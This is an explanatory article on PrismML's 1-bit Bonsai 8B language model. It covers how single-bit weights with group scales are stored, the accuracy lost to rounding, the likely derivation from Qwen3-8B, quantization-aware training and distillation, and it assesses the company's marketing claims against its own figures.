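# PrismML's 1-bit Bonsai 8B language model: how it works and how well it performs

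## The launch of Bonsai 8B and the background needed to follow it

The Californian company PrismML released Bonsai 8B on 31 March 2026. Bonsai 8B is a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text. It has 8.19 billion weights, the learned numbers that determine how the network responds, and each weight takes one of two values. Most models of that size use 16 bits per weight and take up about 16 GB, while Bonsai 8B takes up 1.15 GB, which is small enough for a phone. PrismML describes it as the first commercially viable 1-bit language model.

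PrismML (2026) announced the model in a press release from Pasadena on the day the start-up came out of stealth, having worked until then without publicity. It released two smaller models at the same time, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights. All three are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the files and run them on their own machine, and the Apache 2.0 licence permits changes and commercial use free of charge. PrismML put their memory needs, from largest to smallest, at 1, 0.5 and 0.24 GB, but the files are a little larger. Willison (2026) listed them the next day at 1.16 GB, 572 MB and 248 MB in the format for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. The versions for MLX, Apple's software for its own chips, were 1.3 GB, 645 MB and 285 MB.

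PrismML's headline claims compare Bonsai 8B with 16-bit models that have about as many weights. The company called it 14 times smaller, 8 times faster and 4 to 5 times more energy-efficient, and "competitive" with them on standard tests. *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit*, the page that accompanies one of the downloads, lists 16.38 GB for the 16-bit format and 1.15 GB for the smallest 1-bit file, a ratio of 14.2. The MLX format uses slightly more storage per weight, so its ratio is 12.8. The speed claim matches PrismML's result with MLX on one Apple chip, the M4 Pro, but with llama.cpp on the same chip the model was only 5.4 times faster.

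PrismML also wrote that its method cuts memory and computation "without sacrificing reasoning performance". Its own launch figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. The strongest 16-bit rival, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, averaged 79.3 on PrismML's six tests, against 70.5 for Bonsai 8B, and scored higher on every test. In July, PrismML's chief executive, Babak Hassibi, acknowledged that compression reduces accuracy somewhat, according to The Standard's *Apple in talks with startup firm to shrink AI models*.

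### The company and its backers

PrismML's *About us* gives the titles of its four co-founders. Hassibi, a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), is chief executive. Sahin Lale and Omead Pooladzandi jointly head research, and Reza Sadri is vice-president for strategy. The company says it began as a team of Caltech researchers, though Pooladzandi earned a doctorate at UCLA, on optimization methods for deep learning, according to AI Council's *Omead Pooladzandi*.

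PrismML says the technology is based on proprietary intellectual property from Caltech. In the press release, Hassibi described years of work on the mathematical theory of compressing a network while keeping its ability to reason, but the release includes none of that theory.

PrismML's backers are the venture capital firms Khosla Ventures and Cerberus Ventures, along with Google and Caltech, which gave compute grants (time on their computers). PrismML trained the model on v4 TPUs, a generation of Google's own AI chips. The press release doesn't give the amount invested. The usual figure, $16.25 million, comes from Rosenbush's Wall Street Journal article *PrismML, which says its 1-bit LLM achieves radical compression without sacrificing performance*, which describes it as "SAFE and seed funding". In a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, the investor pays now and receives shares later,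 usually at a price that depends on the next funding round. This is very little money for a company that trains language models, which is one reason to ask how much of the training PrismML did itself.

The press release quotes four people who are not on PrismML's staff, but all four have some tie to the company. The release identifies Vinod Khosla and Amir Salek of Cerberus as investors. Bill Jia is a vice-president of engineering at Google. The release describes Ion Stoica as a co-founder of Databricks and a professor at Berkeley, but PrismML's website also lists Stoica as an adviser. None of the four mentions a test of the model.

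Early press coverage offered little evidence for checking PrismML's claims. The Register's *PrismML debuts energy-sipping 1-bit LLM in bid to free AI* opened by saying that the model "outperforms weightier models", which is true of seven of the eleven rivals in PrismML's own table. Payne (2026), in *PrismML 1-bit AI model for IoT and edge devices*, more carefully attributed the size, speed and energy figures to the company. PrismML drew wider attention in July 2026, when it fitted a model with 27 billion weights onto an iPhone. Tilley covered this for The Information in *Khosla-Backed Startup Claims Breakthrough With Largest-Ever AI Model on an iPhone*. The Next Web's *Apple is in talks with the startup shrinking a 27B AI model* then reported Hassibi's account of early discussions with Apple, which did not comment. On 24 November 2026, PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* announced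 another 27-billion-weight model, this one with three possible values per weight.

### Weights, tokens and memory

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic. Bonsai 8B has 36 layers. In each, the network multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer. Training sets the weights by running the network on a huge amount of text and repeatedly making small adjustments to each weight until the network predicts well what comes next. The weights then stay fixed, and a released model is mostly a file containing them.

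Bonsai 8B takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of 151,936. To generate an answer, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each repetition uses nearly all the weights, so a 500-token answer requires 500 passes through almost the whole file.

Computers store numbers in bits, each a 0 or a 1, and eight bits make a byte. *Bonsai 2 27B* (Cornelißen, 2026), an introduction to PrismML's later work, explains that ordinary models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible patterns, enough to record a weight quite precisely. People in the field call this format FP16 or, loosely, "full precision". It uses two bytes per weight, so 8.19 billion weights take up 16.38 GB, the figure PrismML gives.

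Many phones have ten times that much storage, but the weights have to stay in working memory, the faster and much smaller store that holds whatever the processor is using. The network needs nearly every weight for every token, and fetching them from storage each time would be far too slow. Recent iPhones have roughly 8 to 12 GB of working memory, which the weights must share with the operating system, other apps and the data the model keeps about the conversation so far. PrismML is therefore right that a 16-bit model with 8 billion weights won't fit on an iPhone.

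### Fewer bits per weight

The standard remedy is quantization, which means storing the weights in fewer bits than were used in training. Four bits allow 16 possible values. If these are 0.005 apart, the invented weights 0.031, −0.012, 0.004 and −0.027 round to 0.030, −0.010, 0.005 and −0.025. Each weight changes slightly, but their relative sizes are roughly preserved. One bit allows only two values, so each weight keeps its sign, but all four must share one size, such as their average size of 0.0185. They become 0.0185, −0.0185, 0.0185 and −0.0185, which makes the third weight more than four times its original size.

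The saving grows in step with the coarseness. For a model with 8.19 billion weights, before any overhead, the sizes work out as follows:

| Bits per weight | Possible values | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 16.38 GB |
| 8 | 256 | 8.19 GB |
| 4 | 16 | 4.10 GB |
| 2 | 4 | 2.05 GB |
| 1 | 2 | 1.02 GB |

Real files are somewhat bigger than the number of bits per weight implies, because they also store the scales needed to interpret the rounded values, and because many formats keep the more sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) lists a 27-billion-weight model at 54 GB in 16 bits and "a good 4-bit build" at 18 GB, which is a third of the 16-bit size rather than a quarter.

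Long before Bonsai 8B, 4-bit versions were the usual compromise between size and quality for people running models at home, because they lose so little quality. For an 8-billion-weight model they take about 4 to 5 GB, which fits on most laptops and, barely, on the best-equipped phones. *PRISM* (2026), a paper named after a mathematical bound and not the company, reports measurements of one model at many precisions. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, a common 4-bit format changed the model's risk (its average loss on the test) by 0.012 relative to 16 bits, a 3-bit format by 0.024 and a 2-bit format by 0.112. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the changes were 0.006, 0.010 and 0.114. A 5-bit format did slightly worse than the 4-bit one on both tests, but the jump between three bits and two is far too large to be noise of that kind, which is why a usable 1-bit model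 would be surprising.

Those formats round a model after it has been trained. A model that adapts to rounding during training can use fewer bits, and Apple had already shipped one. According to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Apple compressed the language model that runs on its devices to 2 bits per weight. Only the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers, kept 4 bits. Apple used quantization-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights as it trains and so learns to work with them.

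### The claim to be first

PrismML headlined its press release "World's First 1-Bit AI Model", but in the text it claims only the first *commercially viable* 1-bit language models. In its launch post, *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai*, the company argues that earlier low-bit models lost too much of their ability to follow instructions, reason over several steps and use software tools reliably for anyone to build a serious product on them. This describes the problem reasonably well but sets no threshold for commercial viability, and PrismML named no customer at launch. Running the model also required PrismML's own modified copies of llama.cpp or MLX at the time. The standard llama.cpp now runs the 1-bit version, according to *Bonsai 8B*, a page of PrismML's documentation. Because Apple's 2-bit model was already in use, PrismML's claim to be first depends largely on the difference between two bits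 and one.

It also depends on what counts as 1-bit. Developers of low-bit models often leave some layers at higher precision, as Apple did, and report the average number of bits per weight. PrismML says it used 1-bit weights throughout, including in the embeddings, the attention and MLP layers that make up the body of the network, and the final layer that scores the next token. By that standard, Bonsai 8B has a better claim to be called 1-bit than most models. Its file is 1.15 GB, rather than the 1.02 GB that one bit per weight would give, because each group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale.

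How PrismML made the model is much less clear from the launch material. The company wrote that it "creates models with a native 1-bit structure" and that it trained this one on Google's chips, which could easily be read as training from scratch. But a February draft of the announcement, which PrismML (2026) left on its website and which dates from when the company was still called Prismatic, describes the model as "quantized to 1-bit precision", which suggests that PrismML compressed an existing model. The draft has unfilled placeholders and deserves little weight alone. However, PrismML also gives Bonsai 8B's architecture as that of Qwen3-8B, and its *Ternary-Bonsai-8B-gguf* names Qwen3-8B as the base model of a sister version whose weights take three values. If Bonsai 8B began the same way, much of its knowledge comes from Alibaba's training, and PrismML's contribution is the compression.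 That would still be a considerable achievement, given how much ordinary models degrade at two bits, but it is different from training a 1-bit model from scratch.

All three headline ratios compare Bonsai 8B with a 16-bit model, which few people would run on a laptop or phone. Bonsai 8B is about fourteen times smaller than the 16-bit model, but only about four times smaller than a 4-bit build, which takes up 4 to 5 GB. The 16-bit version does not fit on the iPhone 17 Pro Max, so PrismML used a 4-bit model as the baseline there. Bonsai 8B generated text about three times as fast as that model and used roughly half the energy per token.

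## How a weight is stored in one bit

The Bonsai 8B file holds little besides signs. It contains one bit, b, for every weight, and one 16-bit number, the scale s, for every 128 neighbouring weights. The program that runs the model restores each weight with the formula

w = s(2b − 1)

The bracket equals 1 when b is 1 and −1 when b is 0, so the weight is either s or −s. All 128 weights in a group therefore differ only in sign. PrismML's *Introduction*, the opening page of its documentation, gives the two values as −1 and +1, which leaves out the scale.

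A layer's weights are arranged in matrices. Each row of a matrix produces one output by multiplying each input by the corresponding weight and adding the results. Most rows in Bonsai 8B have 4,096 weights, divided into 32 groups that each have their own scale, s. The weights in a group differ only in sign, so the program can add or subtract each input according to the weight's sign bit, then multiply the group's total by s.

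A group takes 128 bits for the signs and 16 for the scale, which makes 144 bits, or 18 bytes. That gives

1 + 16/128 = 1.125 bits per weight

and, at eight bits to the byte, a total of

8.19 billion × 1.125 / 8 = 1.15 billion bytes, or 1.15 GB.

In the 16-bit format the same 128 weights fill 256 bytes, and 256 divided by 18 is the 14.2 behind PrismML's "14 times smaller".

The group size of 128 is a compromise between storage and how closely each scale fits its weights. With groups of 32, the scales would add half a bit per weight, and the weights would take up 1.54 GB. Groups of 256 would reduce that to 1.09 GB, but each scale would have to fit twice as many weights. PrismML's software at first supported groups of both 32 (Q1_0) and 128 (Q1_0_g128), according to vrwallace, a developer who adapted the two formats to Intel's graphics chips. In April 2026 a collaborator on the code told pl752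 (2026), another contributor, that the 32-weight format would be removed and the 128-weight format would take its name. Q1_0_g128 in material from the launch is therefore the same format as Q1_0 in PrismML's *Formats & Runtime Support*, which lists it at about 1.13 bits per weight.

Apple's MLX needs slightly more room because it restores weights with a more general formula, a scale times the bit plus an offset. Formats with many possible values can use the offset to shift their range up or down. Bonsai's two values are symmetric around zero, so PrismML sets the MLX scale to 2s and the offset to −s. A bit of 1 still gives 2s − s = s, and a bit of 0 still gives −s. The offset adds no information, but MLX stores it as a second 16-bit number for each group. This raises storage to 1 + 32/128 = 1.25 bits per weight, or 1.28 GB for all the weights. The download is 1.30 GB because it also includes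 the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and some settings.

These savings last only while the software keeps the weights packed. A program that doesn't support the format will either fail to load the file or, as PrismML warns, expand the weights to a larger format as it runs. At 16 bits, the weights would take up 16.38 GB again.

### What plain rounding costs

The formula doesn't specify where the signs and scales come from. The simplest method is to take them from an ordinary trained model, keeping the sign of each weight and choosing the scale that best fits each group. If the four invented weights from the earlier example form a group, its scale is their average size, 0.0185.

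| Original weight | Bit | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 1 | 0.0185 | 0.0125 |
| −0.012 | 0 | −0.0185 | 0.0065 |
| 0.004 | 1 | 0.0185 | −0.0145 |
| −0.027 | 0 | −0.0185 | −0.0085 |

The usual measure of such errors is the sum of their squares divided by the sum of the squared original weights. Squaring keeps positive and negative errors from canceling. Here the squared errors add up to 0.000481 and the squared weights to 0.00185, so rounding leaves an error of 26%. A scale of 0.025 would leave 35%, and a scale of 0.010 would leave 42%. Rounding the same weights to 4 bits left an error of about 0.5%.

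The average size is always the best scale, and the proof is short. The right bit is the one that keeps the sign, because s is closer than −s to any positive weight, and −s is closer to any negative one. For n weights the total squared error is then

Σ(|w| − s)² = Σw² − 2sΣ|w| + ns².

Its derivative with respect to s is −2Σ|w| + 2ns, which is zero when s = Σ|w|/n, the mean absolute value. Putting that back in leaves an average squared error of

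mean(w²) − (mean |w|)².

The loss from rounding a group of weights to one bit is measured by the variance of their sizes. If every weight in the group had the same size, rounding would lose nothing.

In trained networks they differ a lot. The weights roughly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, centred on zero, with many small weights and a few large ones. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The squared error left is therefore

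σ² − (2/π)σ² = (1 − 2/π)σ² ≈ 0.36σ²,

or about 36% of the variance. Giving each group its own scale barely changes that figure if all groups are alike. It helps in practice because weights run larger in some parts of a matrix than in others.

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) calculated the same quantity for slightly finer formats in their paper on *ThinkBit*, a Microsoft method for compressing models to about two bits per weight. They also assumed normally distributed weights, groups of 128 and the best scale for each group. The table shows their results alongside the one-bit figure derived above.

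| Allowed values, times the scale | Bits per weight, with scale | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | 1.125 | 36% |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1.71 | 19% |
| −2, −1, 0, 1 | 2.125 | 15% |
| −4 to 3 | 3.125 | 4% |

Adding zero as a third value nearly halves the error, because the many weights close to zero no longer have to be rounded to a larger positive or negative value. PrismML uses these three-value, or ternary, weights throughout its newer Bonsai 2 family. Adding a fourth value reduces the error much less, partly because this 2-bit grid is lopsided, with two negative values and only one positive.

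If the inputs to a row of weights are unrelated to one another, a 36% error in the weights causes an error in the row's output that averages 36% of the output's variance. The typical error is then about 60% as large as the typical output. The next layer takes this output as its input and adds its own errors, and this repeats through all 36 layers.

### Why rounding alone would ruin the model

Several groups have rounded the weights of Qwen3-8B, whose architecture Bonsai 8B shares, and its performance collapses well before one bit. They mostly report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 14 means the model does as well as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens each time, so lower is better. In *TTQ* (2026), plain rounding raised Qwen3-8B's average perplexity on three sets of text from 14.1 to 14.9 at four bits, 18.4 at three and about 5,367 at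 two.

*An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an even worse result at two bits for the base version of the model, which Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions. Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell from 76.7 to 24.7, about what guessing among the four options would achieve. Its perplexity on one set of text was 7 before rounding and 9.3 million after, far worse than the 151,936 it would have scored by giving all 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability.

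Part of that damage probably comes from poor scales. Zheng and colleagues used one scale for an entire row in this test. Plain rounding also usually sets the scale by the largest weights, which wastes most of the few values available. But even with the best scale for every group, one bit leaves more than twice the error of two bits and about nine times the error of three, and the harm is already easy to measure at three bits. I can't see how plain rounding could produce a usable 1-bit version of this model.

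A better way of approximating the weights would not be enough either, because information theory shows that no scheme using one bit per normally distributed number can get the average squared error below 25% of the variance. A scheme can still improve by choosing which errors to make, since an error in one weight can offset an error in another.

The four weights can illustrate this too. If their inputs are 1, 1, 3 and 1, the original weights give an output of 0.031 − 0.012 + 0.012 − 0.027 = 0.004. The rounded ones give 0.0185 × (1 − 1 + 3 − 1) = 0.037, which is far too high. Flipping the sign of the first weight, the largest of the four, so that 0.031 becomes −0.0185, raises the squared error in the weights from 26% to 150%. But the output becomes 0.0185 × (−1 − 1 + 3 − 1) = 0, much closer to the correct 0.004. For other inputs the flip would make the output worse, so a real method has to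 find signs and scales that work well across the inputs the network actually receives.

GPTQ, a widely used method, does a simple version of this. It rounds a matrix one column at a time and, after each column, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports that at 3.125 bits per weight, plain rounding raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity on one set of text from 9.73 to 16.30, while GPTQ raised it only to 12.77. But when Zheng and colleagues used GPTQ at two bits in the test with one scale per row, they again found MMLU scores at the level of guessing.

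Going further requires training. Sukthanker and Cameron compressed Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family, to an average of about two bits per weight in the body of the network, using an elaborate search for the best rounded values. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 14.8, compared with 91.2 for the original. They then froze the rounded values and trained only the scales and normalization parameters, less than 1% of the model, to reproduce the original's predictions. The score rose to 47.5, and perplexity fell from 46.9 to 19.5, close to the original's 16.7.

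The typical scale had moved by only about 6%, and not towards a better fit with the original weights. The squared error in the weights stayed at around 39%, although the best-fitting scales would have cut it to 28%. So the model recovered most of its ability to predict text while its weights stayed as far from the originals as before. This is the most encouraging evidence I know of for 1-bit models, because it means that a good model in the same format is still possible even though the 36% figure rules out plain rounding. It also shows that small repairs have limits, since 47.5 is barely half of the original score.

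### What "end to end" covers

PrismML calls Bonsai 8B a 1-bit model "end to end", with "no higher-precision escape hatches". PrismML's documentation gives enough of the network's dimensions to count the weights in each part and calculate how much storage the format saves there.

| Part | Weights | Size at 16 bits | Size in Q1_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.62 billion | 1.24 GB | 88 MB |
| Attention | 1.51 billion | 3.02 GB | 212 MB |
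| Feed-forward (MLP) layers | 5.44 billion | 10.87 GB | 764 MB |
| Output head | 0.62 billion | 1.24 GB | 88 MB |
| Total | 8.19 billion | 16.38 GB | 1,152 MB |

The embeddings turn each token in the vocabulary into a row of 4,096 numbers that the network takes as input. Bonsai 8B stores each row as 4,096 signs and 32 scales, which take up 576 bytes instead of 8,192. The attention matrices let the network combine information from different tokens, the feed-forward layers process each token separately, and the output head scores every candidate for the next token.

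If PrismML had left the embeddings and the output head at 16 bits, they would take up 2.49 GB, more than twice the size of the whole Bonsai file, and the total would be about 3.5 GB. PrismML emphasizes that the model is 1-bit "end to end", and the small file size depends largely on this.

The normalization parameters, which adjust the size of the values passing between layers, stay at higher precision, according to bopi-bot's *1-bit Bonsai 8B* (2026), a summary of PrismML's white paper. There are only about 300,000 of them, so they take up around a megabyte at most. The 64 million scales also stay at higher precision, and at two bytes each they account for a ninth of the file.

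The 1-bit format also applies only to the weights. The activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs, need many more possible values. For example, vrwallace's routines for Intel chips multiply the 1-bit weights by 8-bit activations. The KV cache, the model's working memory of the text so far, consists of stored activations, so shrinking the weights doesn't shrink it.

### Why "2-bit" files are larger than their label

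Few low-bit models apply their format as uniformly as Bonsai 8B, so a model's label is a poor guide to its size. Sukthanker and Cameron calculated the average number of bits per weight in several published versions of Qwen3-8B by dividing each version's total size by its number of weights. Bonsai 8B averaged 1.13 bits, almost exactly what its format implies. Two popular "2-bit" files for llama.cpp averaged 2.54 and 3.21 bits (2.61 and 3.28 GB in total), mainly because they keep some parts at higher precision.

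The gap was widest for EfficientQAT, a 2-bit training method whose official version leaves the embeddings and output head at 16 bits. Its file is 4.35 GB, or 4.25 bits per weight. The embeddings and output head take up 2.49 GB, and the other 1.86 GB holds the 2-bit weights with their scales and offsets.

A ternary weight has three possible values, which in theory need only about 1.58 bits. But PrismML's first ternary models store each weight in 2 bits, which leaves one of the four possible values unused. With the scales included, the 8-billion-weight version takes 2.13 bits per weight and 2.18 GB in total, nearly twice as much as the 1-bit model.

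## How the model was made, and earlier 1-bit models

Bonsai 8B is a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which outscored it on all six of PrismML's tests. PrismML did not mention Qwen in its press release, and it listed Qwen3 8B only as a competitor in its launch post. The evidence that Bonsai 8B is built from Qwen3-8B comes from the company's more technical pages and from people who read them closely.

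PrismML appears to have made the 1-bit model from Alibaba's trained Qwen3-8B. The shared architecture is weak evidence for this, since anyone can train a new network with Alibaba's published dimensions from scratch. But PrismML writes on one of the download pages that its 1-bit method "will be applied to newer bases", which implies that the method needs an existing model, and its documentation describes all Bonsai models as "quantized". bopi-bot's summary of the white paper says directly that the 1-bit model was built from Qwen3-8B, with the architecture unchanged. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, cited page 4 of a PrismML document as showing that the 1-bit and ternary models are all based on the corresponding Qwen3 model.

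Anyone with the two files could test this by comparing the signs of their weights. The signs in two unrelated networks should agree about half the time, so agreement well above that between Bonsai 8B and Qwen3-8B would show that one came from the other. Low agreement would be harder to interpret, because some compression methods mix the weights together before rounding them.

Cost also suggests that PrismML did not train the model from scratch. Alibaba reports training the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations for 8.19 billion weights. A v4 TPU performs at most 275 trillion operations per second. At an average of 40% of that speed, training would take 4.5 million chip-hours and cost over $13 million at roughly $3 an hour. PrismML had raised $16.25 million in total.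 Google's compute grant could have covered some of the cost, so this estimate does not prove that PrismML adapted an existing model, but doing so would be much cheaper. For example, training the same network on 10 billion tokens would take about 1,200 chip-hours and cost less than $4,000.

The press release is therefore misleading in describing models with "a native 1-bit structure". People in the field generally use "native" for models that compute with low-bit weights from the start of training, but in Bonsai's case the word can only describe the finished file. The statement that PrismML trained the model on Google's chips may well be true, because compressing a model this far probably involves a lot of further training.

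### What remains undisclosed

PrismML has not published its algorithm, the text it used or the amount of computing involved. Its launch post promised "full technical details" of training in the white paper, and a PrismML reference page lists "training approach" among the paper's contents. But bopi-bot found no training details in the paper. According to bopi-bot's summary, PrismML attributes the method only to "proprietary Caltech intellectual property" and "mathematically grounded advances". The type of chip is public, but not how many PrismML used, for how long, or whether it retrained all the weights or only some of them. Without these details, people who can run the finished model still can't apply the method to another one.

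Outsiders have labeled the method in two ways. bopi-bot calls it post-training quantization, while *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (Ogilvy, 2026) calls it quantization-aware training. Neither quotes a description of the algorithm. The labels may not conflict, because some people use "post-training" for anything done to a model after its original training, while others reserve it for methods that round the weights with little or no further training.

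PrismML most likely started with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B weights and trained the model further with rounded ones. The best clue is in its documentation, where PrismML explains that Bonsai's ternary weights "are trained with group size 128" and so don't fit llama.cpp's existing ternary formats, which use groups of 256. Group size matters in training only if the model is already computing with grouped, rounded weights. This remark is about the ternary models rather than the 1-bit one, and "trained" may be loose wording. But plain rounding ruins Qwen3-8B even at two bits, which also suggests that the 1-bit model needed further training.

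### Training through the rounding step

A network learns from gradients, which measure how much the loss, the network's error on the training text, would change if each weight changed slightly. Rounding to one bit makes the gradient zero everywhere except at a weight of exactly zero, where the rounded value jumps and the gradient is undefined. For example, a weight of 0.004 rounds to 0.0185. After a slight change it is still positive and still rounds to 0.0185, so the loss stays the same. Ordinary training would therefore never change a weight's sign.

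The usual solution is to keep two versions of each weight during training: a precise one, w, and the rounded one, ŵ, that the network actually uses. Each step first rounds the weights,

ŵ = s · sign(w), where s is the mean of |w| over the group,

then runs the network with ŵ, calculates the gradient of the loss L with respect to ŵ, and applies it to w:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂ŵ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Researchers call this the straight-through estimator, because the gradient passes through the rounding step as if the rounding weren't there. According to *Mirror Descent View for Neural Network Quantization* (2019), most work on quantized networks uses the same general scheme, gradient descent on precise auxiliary variables. Ogilvy uses the version above for 1-bit weights in groups of 64.

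The invented weight w from the earlier example starts at 0.004. If the network would do better with a negative weight and each step lowers w by 0.001, the rounded value stays at 0.0185 for four steps. On the fifth, w reaches −0.001 and the rounded value changes to about −0.0185. If some batches of text had raised w and others had lowered it, w would have stayed near 0.004 and kept its sign. The precise weight thus keeps a running total of the steps, and its sign flips only when enough of them go in the same direction. A weight that starts at 0.031 needs 32 steps of the same size. This makes a pretrained model a useful starting point, because the signs of its small weights, which matter least on average, are also the easiest to change.

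At the end of training, the developer discards the precise weights and keeps only the signs and scales. This saves memory only in the finished model, because training still requires a precise copy of all 8.19 billion weights, along with the gradients and other working values.

The straight-through estimator uses a gradient that is wrong by design. Bai, Wang and Liberty (2018) noted in *ProxQuant* that little was understood about why it works, especially for binary networks. Their alternative applies ordinary gradients to the precise weights and, between steps, pulls those weights towards the allowed values.

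Another approach replaces the abrupt sign function with a smooth one and gradually sharpens it. *Cross-Layer Error Compensation and Finite-Sample Feature-Statistics Matching for Extreme Low-Bit Quantization* (2026) describes a version that starts, as Bonsai apparently did, from a trained model. Each weight is

ŵ = s · tanh(βz),

where z is the number being trained and tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. At first β is 1 and the curve is gentle, so ŵ can take any value between −s and s. During training β rises to 16, and the curve becomes so steep that almost every weight ends up near one extreme or the other. For the last 20% of the steps the network computes with the exact signs, while the gradients still follow the smooth curve.

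According to the paper, the starting values reproduce the original model exactly, but its formula prevents this by limiting each weight to 95% of the scale. If four weights were 0.031, −0.012, 0.004 and −0.027, the two large ones would shrink to 0.0176 and −0.0176, and the two small ones would stay the same. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 45% of them are over the limit. This still changes the weights much less than rounding them to one bit at the start would.

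Ogilvy cites ParetoQ, a study of training at one to four bits, which found that a fixed amount of training gives the best results when most of it is done at full precision and only a short final stage uses rounded weights. This supports PrismML's apparent approach, since Alibaba had already done the long full-precision stage.

Ogilvy instead trained networks from scratch, with training determining whether each group of weights used 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits. In a pilot with 58 million weights, 69% of the groups ended up at one bit. The output head averaged 1.09 bits, while parts of the first feed-forward layer averaged up to 2.5. If large pretrained models behave similarly, PrismML took less risk than it sounds by using one bit in the output head, and the restriction to one bit probably did more harm in the early feed-forward layers. But the pilot model was tiny and trained on simple children's stories,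 and Ogilvy did not compare the method with Bonsai.

### Learning from the original model's outputs

Training needs a target as well as a way to update the weights. The target could be the next token in ordinary text, as in the original training. But Alibaba has not released the text it used for Qwen3, and training on other text could make the model lose skills. Distillation avoids much of this problem by using the original model's predictions as the target.

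Suppose that at some point in a text only three tokens are plausible. The original model, or teacher, gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the compressed model, or student, gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p · ln(p/q),

where p is the teacher's probability for each token and q the student's. Here it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. It would be zero if the two models agreed. The gradient for each token's score is simply q − p, so training raises the first token's score and lowers the other two until the student's probabilities match.

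With a teacher, the student learns more from each token of text, because the teacher supplies a probability for all 151,936 tokens at every position, while the text itself shows only which token came next. The text doesn't have to come from Alibaba. Running the teacher adds only about two operations per weight per token to the six for training the student.

PrismML has not said that it used distillation to make Bonsai 8B. Everything it has disclosed about the model is consistent with distillation, but also with training on ordinary text. Distillation is a natural choice for a company that wants to preserve an existing model's behaviour, and ThinkBit, Microsoft's two-bit method, used it to recover much of the ability lost to rounding.

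### Correcting errors one layer at a time

One family of methods uses less computation by rounding the weights without retraining the whole network. These methods build on "Second order derivatives for network pruning: Optimal brain surgeon" (1992), which Hassibi wrote with David Stork more than thirty years before founding PrismML. The paper is about pruning, which means removing weights altogether, but quantization researchers still cite it, for example in *AdpQ* (2024).

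Earlier methods often removed the smallest weights. Hassibi and Stork instead asked how much the network's error would increase if they removed a particular weight and then adjusted all the others as well as possible. Near the end of training, small changes δ to the weights increase the error by approximately

½ δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, is a table of how the effects of each pair of weights interact. Removing weight number q means changing it by −w_q. The best changes to the full set of weights are then

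δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q,

and the error rises by w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq). H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, and e_q simply picks out its q-th column. The method removes the weight with the smallest cost, makes the adjustments and repeats. In one test, Hassibi and Stork pruned a network that converts written English into speech sounds to 1,560 weights. The original researchers had used 18,000.

Rounding a weight is like removing it, except that the weight moves to its rounded value instead of zero. The same formula works if w_q is replaced with w_q minus its rounded value. Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh's group made this substitution in 2022, and GPTQ came out of that work. A full Hessian for an 8-billion-weight model would have about 67 billion billion entries, so GPTQ treats each layer separately and aims only to preserve that layer's outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the Hessian has about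 17 million entries, and all rows of the layer's weight matrix can share it.

Two of the invented weights show how the correction works, and why it works less well at one bit. Rounding the first from 0.031 to 0.0185 makes it 0.0125 too small. If its input has a correlation of 0.8 with the second weight's input, and both inputs vary equally, the best correction is to raise the second weight by 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.010, from −0.012 to −0.002. This removes 64% of the squared error in the output, but the second weight must then be rounded too. On the 4-bit grid from the earlier example, −0.002 would round to 0 and −0.012 to −0.010, so rounding would keep most of the correction. At one bit, the correction can help only if it changes the weight's sign. Here it doesn't, so both values round to −0.0185 and rounding removes the correction.

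No public evidence shows that Bonsai 8B uses a modern version of Optimal Brain Surgeon. Anyone can now use GPTQ and related methods, so Hassibi's work on the method they descend from is little evidence of how PrismML built its model. *1-Bit Models Just Moved the Pareto Frontier*, a blog post by the software company Momento, contrasts Bonsai's "mathematically grounded" compression with rules of thumb applied layer by layer. That would be slight evidence against a method like GPTQ, but the post gives no details that would let a reader judge.

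### The founders' more recent research

PrismML's launch material does not cite a patent or paper as the source of its method, but Hassibi's academic work includes two recent papers on one-bit weights. They suggest what the "mathematical theory" in the press release might refer to.

Rounding a group of weights to one bit loses no information if they all have the same size, so one could train a model so that the sizes end up equal. In *One-Bit Quantization and Sparsification for Multiclass Linear Classification via Regularized Regression*, Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2024) studied this for linear classifiers, which sort data into categories using a single layer of weights. They added to the training objective a penalty that depends only on the largest weight.

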